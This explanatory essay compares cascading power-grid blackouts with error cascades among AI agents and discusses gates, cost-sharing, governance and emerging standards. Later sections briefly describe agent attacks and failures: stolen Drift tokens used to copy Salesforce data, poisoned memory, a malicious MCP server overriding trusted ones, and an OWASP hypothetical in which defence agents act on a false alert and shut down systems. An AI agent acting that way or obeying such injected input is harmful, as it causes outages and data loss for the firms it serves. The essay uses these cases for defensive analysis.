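In the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the voltage was too high. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. Lightly loaded lines tend to push the voltage up, and generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power.

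A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes several weaknesses that combined. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional plants didn't meet the requirements for controlling voltage. Operators also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of that capacity was in use.

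Half an hour earlier, operators had calmed unusual swings in the power flow, but their measures raised the voltage. They were also missing a plant scheduled to help control voltage that day. According to the Government of Spain (2025), it had been reported unavailable the evening before, and the grid operator did not replace it for the middle of the day. When the operator ordered another plant to connect, that plant needed an hour and a half to start.

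At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces a second after that. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reported that at least ten of the disconnections broke the technical requirements.

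By 12:33:19 the grids of Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France tripped at 12:33:21. A direct-current line was the last link to open, at 12:33:24, and Power Magazine reported that it was still sending power out of Spain. The whole sequence took 27 seconds.

The opening of these links left Spain and Portugal without help but protected their neighbours. Part of southwest France had a brief disruption, and the rest of the European system had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

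### Cutting demand and splitting the grid

Relays protect equipment from damage. Operators can also protect the grid as a whole by disconnecting some customers (load shedding) or splitting the grid into separate islands.

Load shedding has a mixed record. In 2003 automatic equipment around Cleveland disconnected about 1,750 MW of demand, which was too little and too late. Northeast Ohio had no equipment triggered by low voltage, which the Task Force's modelling suggests might have acted soon enough to reduce or remove the later overloads. In Texas in 2021, operators made drastic cuts during a winter storm. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026) credits the cuts with preventing a possible blackout of the whole Texas grid that could have lasted weeks.

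In Spain and Portugal, load shedding worked as designed but didn't prevent the blackout. Cutting demand helps when there is too little generation, but it doesn't absorb reactive power, and it may have raised the voltage further by leaving lines more lightly loaded. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that the defence system cannot isolate this kind of incident.

Splitting the grid works only if each separated section can roughly match its generation to its demand. In the 2003 blackout, most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces separated with enough generation to keep their power on. In western New York, about half the demand stayed connected. Other areas separated with too little generation and lost power.

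Those islands formed by accident. Stockton recommends that the United States plan large islands in advance, mainly as a defence against an attack on the grid. These islands would follow the boundaries of existing organisations that balance supply and demand across several states. He acknowledges that California and a few other regions could never generate enough power for all their customers. An island also can't import power if one of its own plants fails.

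Timing is also difficult. Operators who wait for clear signs of a cascade may have only seconds to act, but separating on a warning of an attack that never comes causes a needless shortage. The links are also valuable after a blackout. Red Eléctrica described the connection with neighbouring countries as crucial to Spain's recovery.

Talukdar and colleagues argue that utilities have long used islands without eliminating large blackouts, and that nobody can verify a plan to prevent them all. They recommend ensuring that essential services can run without the grid, for example by fitting traffic lights with batteries. A city can test those batteries, but testing a plan for the whole grid would mean making the grid fail, which no one can do.

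### What agents can share without talking

Agents that never exchange messages may still use the same model, cloud service, memory store or tool, or share a credential such as a password or digital key. If one of these fails, all the agents that depend on it can fail together. A gate on the messages between agents can't prevent this, because the failure doesn't spread through messages.

The outage at Amazon Web Services on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a database service in Northern Virginia. According to Amazon's public summary, two copies of a program that updated the service's internet address had got out of sync. One copy applied an old set of addresses, and the other then deleted that set as out of date. This left the address record empty, so other software could no longer find the database.

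Engineers restored the database within about three hours, but the system that starts new virtual servers depended on the database and had built up a backlog it could not clear. Later, automatic health checks marked some working servers as faulty because their network settings had not arrived yet. The checks kept taking those servers out of use and putting them back until engineers turned off the automatic removal. Like the relays in 2003, the checks responded to one problem as if it were another and reduced the capacity available to everyone. The outage took down many unrelated businesses, including the AI search service Perplexity.

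The second case involved Drift, a chat agent for company websites sold by the American firm Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their other software with access tokens, which are keys that let one program use another without a password. Salesloft reported that an intruder had entered its code-storage account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud systems and stolen customers' tokens.

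Google's threat intelligence team found that the thieves used these tokens from 8 to 18 August to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. They then searched the data for more passwords and keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

Faulty automation caused the first incident, and people with stolen keys caused the second, which didn't require Drift's chat agent to produce any false statements. Both cases are evidence that shared services and credentials are dangerous, but neither involved a chain of agents misleading one another, so they don't show how errors spread through messages.

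### Matching the link to the defence

The people who investigated these incidents did not compare agents with power grids, so the matches in the table are inferences from how each kind of failure spreads.

| Link between agents | Closest failure on a power system | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages passed along a chain | Towers falling along a line | A gate |
| Requests that move to another provider when one fails | Power moving to parallel lines | Spare capacity, and pausing less important work |
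| A service with no substitute | Loss of the only line to a neighbourhood | A second provider or a manual procedure |
| A shared memory store | Rising voltage that disconnects one plant after another | A gate on new entries, or separate stores |
| The same automatic rule or setting | The zone 3 relays of 2003 | Different settings, and changes made in stages |
| A shared credential | No close match | Separate keys with narrow permissions |

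The parallel with blackouts is closest when requests move between providers. Suppose three AI providers each handle 80 requests a second and can manage 100. If one fails and its customers switch automatically, the other two receive 120 each, as in the example with three lines. Agents that resend failed requests make the overload worse. Each remaining provider would turn away 20 requests in the first second, then receive those 20 again in the next second along with 120 new ones.

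Pausing low-priority agents is the equivalent of load shedding. *Removing Nodes in a Network Can Protect Against Cascading Failures* (Physics Today, 2004) describes a similar strategy by the mathematician Adilson Motter. When a busy point in a network fails, an operator shuts down points that create a lot of traffic but relay little for others. In simulations with 5,000 points, the largest part of the network that stayed connected was ten times bigger with these shutdowns than without them.

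George Verghese of MIT doubted that the method would work for power grids, because power doesn't travel from every point to every other as traffic does in the model. The objection is weaker for agents, because they do send separate requests. The pump maker could pause the agents that write marketing text so that those handling orders can still reach the AI model.

A false entry in a shared memory store may come to look better supported if agents that read it write their own conclusions back. This resembles the feedback in Spain, where each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants. But a gate can still help if it checks entries before they go into the store.

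A gate between the customer's agents won't stop a thief who uses a stolen credential to bypass them. The thieves in the Drift case used valid tokens to go straight to Salesforce, so cutting the message path between agents wouldn't have stopped them either. Stockton makes a similar point about the grid, where electrical islands would block disturbances in voltage and frequency but not malicious software moving between utilities' computers. Giving each agent its own key, with access only to the records that agent needs, would limit what a thief could copy.

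### When a second provider helps

Diversity protects against a shared failure only if the alternatives are really separate. Suppose two AI providers are each down 0.1 per cent of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for about half a minute a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud service that both use, they will be down together for at least 53 minutes. The pump maker would therefore need to know where both providers run their models.

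For wrong answers, as opposed to outages, a second provider is less reliable protection, because models from different companies share many blind spots.

Separation also has drawbacks, much as it does for an electrical island. A backup model may do the work less well, and the company has to maintain and test it. Keeping agents' memory stores separate stops corrections from spreading as well as mistakes. In the Drift case, the central connection that exposed so many customers also let two companies cancel all the Salesforce tokens at once.

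The gate itself may depend on a shared service. If the pump maker's gate looks up delivery dates through the same cloud provider that runs its agents, an outage could disable both. Letting everything through would then remove the protection, and blocking everything would stop the business, so the gate should treat these dates like any others it can't confirm. Draft schedules can go ahead with a warning tag, but purchases should wait.

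Talukdar and colleagues' advice about essential services also applies here. The pump maker can switch off its agents for a morning and see whether staff can still find the supplier's number, confirm the delivery of the motors and place an urgent order.

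## Who pays for the barrier when agents belong to different organisations

The Nebraska utility owns all of its lines, so a reinforced tower protects its other towers and saves its crews from rebuilding them. The wrong delivery date came from the supplier but harmed the pump maker, a different company. A gate at the supplier could check the date against the shipping record before anyone relied on it, but the supplier would be paying mainly to protect someone else.

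### One gate and three firms

Suppose the error travels one company further. The pump maker's agent promises finished pumps to a water company, whose agent books a crane and a contractor to install them. As in the earlier example, 20 delivery dates a year are wrong, and a gate stops 14 of them. Each wrong date costs the supplier $500 in complaints and staff time, the pump maker $5,000 and the water company $3,000. The supplier would pay $20,000 a year to run the gate. These figures are invented.

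| Firm | Saves each year | Pays each year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | $7,000 | $20,000 | −$13,000 |
| Pump maker | $70,000 | $0 | +$70,000 |
| Water company | $42,000 | $0 | +$42,000 |
| All three | $119,000 | $20,000 | +$99,000 |

The gate saves almost six times what it costs, but the supplier would lose money by installing it. Economists call the savings at the other two firms an externality, an effect of a decision on people who didn't make it.

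The pump maker could pay the supplier to install the gate. Any yearly payment between $13,000 and $70,000 would leave both better off. Alternatively, their contract could require the supplier to pay for each wrong date. Because the gate prevents 14 errors a year, a charge of about $930 per error would be enough to make installing it worthwhile for the supplier.

Deals over who pays for a gate are harder to reach when there are many customers. If the supplier sells motors to 50 manufacturers, one of them could pay for a gate that protects all 50, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The supplier may also know more than its customers do about how often its agent is wrong.

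The pump maker can install a gate at its own end, and with $70,000 at stake it probably should. But the other 49 manufacturers would each have to do the same. Reid and colleagues also cite some evidence for checking early, from Barrak's study of a chain in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. When the agents in a chain belong to different companies, the company best placed to catch an error may therefore have the least reason to pay for the check.

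Charging for wrong dates also requires proof of who made the mistake. The water company's records may contain only an installation date from the pump maker, and the company has no contract with the motor supplier.

### Who paid for the towers

Even a utility that owns the whole line doesn't keep all the savings from a reinforced tower, because the US government pays for much of the repair after a disaster. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that the Nebraska utility would receive $79.1 million in federal grants after that winter's ice storm. The money covered transmission and distribution lines and roads damaged by heavy equipment. When a flood wrecked one of the utility's dams in 2019, FEMA committed about $50 million, or 75 per cent of the project's cost.

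This aid weakens the utility's reason to prevent damage. FEMA estimated that the structures on the Columbus to Grand Island line would return $4.95 for every dollar invested. If the whole return came from avoided repairs, and the government would have paid 75 per cent of them, the utility would save only $1.24 for each dollar it spent on structures, and the government would save $3.71.

By 2012 the government was reimbursing 65 per cent of the cost of each structure, according to T&D World. At that rate, for each dollar spent, the utility would pay 35 cents and save $1.24, and the government would pay 65 cents and save $3.71. This split is only a rough illustration, because the total saving of $4.95 was a forecast and may have included benefits other than avoided repairs.

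According to FEMA's account of the 2003 storms, the federal government spent more than $5.9 million in total on about 1,120 miles of line belonging to several Nebraska utilities, or roughly $5,300 a mile. By comparison, rebuilding a mile of 230-kilovolt line cost over $200,000.

FEMA also reviewed the design, cost-effectiveness and spacing of the structures it was paying for, sent staff to watch an installation, and required a photograph of every new structure. A weakness of the scheme was that its funding depended on how much emergency aid the government had declared in a previous year, so there was more money for prevention after disasters than after quiet years.

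California and Wisconsin instead made containment a legal duty and left utilities to find the money. With such a rule, nobody has to work out who benefits from each tower. It is especially useful on a shared grid, where one company's neglect can cut off another company's customers, as happened in 2003 when trees in Ohio were left untrimmed. The task force that investigated that blackout made mandatory reliability standards, with penalties, its first recommendation, and Congress provided for them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Rules still need enforcement. In the Spanish blackout of 2025, some plants broke existing requirements.

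Among agents, an insurer that covered all three firms would come closest to the federal government's position. It would pay for the idle crew and the unused crane, so it would have much more reason to subsidise the supplier's gate than an insurer that covered only the supplier.

### One organisation, several or none in charge

Whether the firms can share the cost of a gate depends partly on the rules that bind them. In an August 2026 report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may take part under agreed rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. The table applies their analysis to a gate.

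| Who can | One organisation in charge | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a gate? | The organisation, at any handoff | Each firm around its own agents, and the operator of any shared channel | Each firm around its own agents |
| See the whole path? | The organisation, if it keeps complete logs | No single firm, unless the rules provide for shared monitoring | Nobody |
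| Stop the chain? | The organisation | Each firm for its own agents, and a shared platform if the rules allow | Each firm for its own agents only |
| Trace an error? | The organisation | The firms together, if their records can be joined | Nobody reliably, since many agents have no identity that others can check |

#### One organisation

A company that runs every agent can use all the controls for cascading errors. Reid and colleagues advise it to consider first whether a fixed sequence of steps would do the job without an autonomous agent. If it needs agents, it can require structured forms at handoffs, check for implausible values between steps, and save earlier states to return to. It can also find out which agents share a model. Finally, it can compare the final result with the user's original request, because the whole task can go wrong even if every agent does its own part correctly.

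The payment problem can also arise inside one company. Reid and colleagues also count a division or team with its own authority as an organisation. If the purchasing department pays for a gate that mainly saves the assembly department money, the two departments are in much the same position as the supplier and the pump maker.

A company can also misjudge which tier it is in. It may build a customer-service agent to serve people and control everything on its own side, but if a customer sends an agent to make the enquiry, the system includes an agent the company doesn't govern.

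#### Several under agreed rules

The supplier and the pump maker could agree on rules themselves or trade through a marketplace that sets them. A shared message format would help but wouldn't be enough. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange a record for coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent takes this to mean 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent takes it to mean 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents have used the format correctly, so a gate that checks only the format would pass the record.

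The agreement therefore has to define the terms as well as the fields. Reid and colleagues also suggest that, before either agent commits, both send a structured statement of what they have agreed, followed by a waiting period in which people can cancel. This would give the pump maker a chance to notice a difference between the two firms' records. It wouldn't reveal the wrong date for the motors, because both agents would state 14 May.

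The firms need compatible records to trace that error, but each normally keeps its own logs. Reid and colleagues propose a shared way to identify agents, a log that reveals any tampering, and a cryptographic signature from each firm on the record of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the firm vouched for the record, though the record could still be false. If the supplier had signed a message giving 14 May, the pump maker would have good evidence for its claim.

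Some losses have no single culprit even when the logs are complete. Reid and colleagues describe failures that emerge from many individually reasonable actions. A charge per error can't cover these losses because no firm made an error. The agreement would have to share them in some other way.

#### An open environment

Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent in an open environment as untrusted. A company can set limits on what its own agents accept, spend and do, but it can't make other companies check their messages.

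Identity is a basic obstacle, because penalties and a bad reputation will have little effect if a supplier's agent can return under a new name after every mistake. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

Technical standards for checkable identities already exist, but no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. They suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to do this for agents, but report that none had taken on the task. This suggestion is the closest parallel in their report to the public money for Nebraska's towers.

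Nobody can stop a whole cascade in an open environment either. If a false or malicious entry spreads through a shared tool registry, each operator can halt only its own part. Financial markets have circuit breakers, registries can restore earlier versions, and cybersecurity teams coordinate their responses to attacks. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to combine these methods, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted the other operators' business.

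Much of this concerns arrangements that are only beginning to appear. For example, Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. There is therefore some time to agree on rules, but little experience to base them on.

### What exists in late 2026

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, prepared its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 specialists (OWASP, 2025). The list includes a category called "Cascading Failures". Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, describes a cascading failure in the presentation *Agentic Security* as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and does more harm through their chained actions.

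His example is an agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. Other defence agents accept the alert and shut down systems or cut them off from the network, so the company causes its own outage. The case is plausible, but he doesn't link it to a real incident. When OWASP launched the list, it named known exploits for several other categories, such as poisoned memory, but none for cascading failures.

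Sotiropoulos recommends limits on how much agents can do and how fast, separation between groups of agents, signed messages and detailed logs. The limits could reduce the pump maker's loss, and the logs could help it trace the error. Signing wouldn't stop the wrong date, because the message did come from the supplier's agent.

Agents from different companies can communicate through common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to one another. Sotiropoulos reported near-universal adoption of such protocols in January 2026, but called the ways of naming, identifying and trusting agents "emerging but immature". He found that agent registries were well supported in standards but weakly implemented. Different vendors' identity systems may not work together, and Reid and colleagues found that no institution is clearly responsible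 for the layer that would connect them.

Payments are further ahead. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. This would help the water company find out which agent had booked the crane, but not whether the date behind the booking was right.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is the closest thing to a standard way of attaching gates. It defines hooks, which are points in an agent platform where other software can enforce a policy while the agent is running. The same policy can then work on platforms from different makers. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. The pump maker could attach a gate to a hook, but the gate would still need the carrier's records, and someone would still have to pay for it.

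AIUC-1, a standard for assessing agent systems, goes further on records by requiring logs of the full chain of agents' actions, according to Reid and colleagues. It binds only the companies that adopt it, and OWASP's list is guidance. None of these documents requires the supplier to check a delivery date for the pump maker's benefit.

General law still applies to companies that use agents. But in August 2026, Reid and colleagues wrote that many regulatory regimes rest on general principles, and that nobody had yet worked out how these apply to agents. They left that analysis to lawyers and regulators. For the pump maker, a contract is the most practical tool. It could define the delivery date, require the supplier to check it against the shipping record, set a charge for each error, and specify whose records count in a dispute.

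### Should everyone have to install a gate?

The main argument for common requirements is that private deals leave out those who can't easily bargain, such as the water company and the 50 manufacturers. A supplier that installs a gate may also lose business to a cheaper one that doesn't, if customers can't tell how reliable the dates are. Reid and colleagues argue similarly that when resources are shared, a company that restrains its agents loses out to those that don't, and they conclude that the shared rules have to enforce the limits.

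They also argue that shared identity, monitoring and emergency controls are cheaper to build now than after many agents are in use, when adding the controls may be impossible. The forecast is reasonable, but they don't estimate either cost.

A universal rule could waste money at small firms. If the supplier sent only two wrong dates a year, a gate that stopped 70 per cent of errors would save the three firms a total of about $11,900, less than its $20,000 cost. Wisconsin's distance limit applies only to lines of 300 kilovolts and above. A rule for agents could likewise apply only to purchases above a certain amount, or to companies that send dates to many others.

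False blocks add up along a chain. If each of three firms has a gate that independently holds back 2 per cent of correct messages, about 6 per cent of correct messages will be delayed at least once. The firm that blocks a message may not be the one harmed by the delay. A supplier that must pay for sending wrong dates, but not for sending dates late, will be tempted to hold back any date that looks doubtful, so a contract should probably set a charge for both.

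People can also set standards before they understand the failures. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added a category for abuse of MCP and plug-ins, because the company's original list predated standardisation around them. In one of the new attacks, a malicious server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones. A binding rule based on the original list could have missed this attack, which the common protocol helped make possible.

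More data would help, but companies tend to keep their failures private. Reid and colleagues found no central collection of the subtler failures that companies discover internally. Requiring companies to keep records and report serious failures is a safer first step than requiring a particular design of gate, because it doesn't depend on knowing which gates work.

Whoever runs a shared gate also gains power. A marketplace that checks every message could see competitors' orders and delivery dates, decide whose messages to delay, and charge for access. It might even have its own agents trading there.

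Companies that help write a standard may also benefit from it. Zenity, a security company, announced the Agent Control Standard, and Sotiropoulos lists Zenity's chief technology officer among the expert reviewers of OWASP's work on agents. Such companies have useful experience, and California's ten-tower limit also came from industry. But a rule requiring a particular kind of product would favour the firms that already sell it.

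A shared gate could also fail for everyone at once. If it wrongly marked 14 May as confirmed, every company that relied on it would accept that date. If it went offline, all their orders might stop. Even separate gates could fail together if a standard gave them all the same flawed setting, as happened with the zone 3 relays in 2003.

Wisconsin limits how far a power-line collapse may spread but lets utilities choose how to comply. A similar rule for agents could reduce these dangers by forbidding large purchases based on unconfirmed dates and letting each company choose how to confirm them. The supplier might use a program that reads its shipping record, while the pump maker might have an employee phone the carrier. Inspectors could test both methods with dates they know to be wrong.
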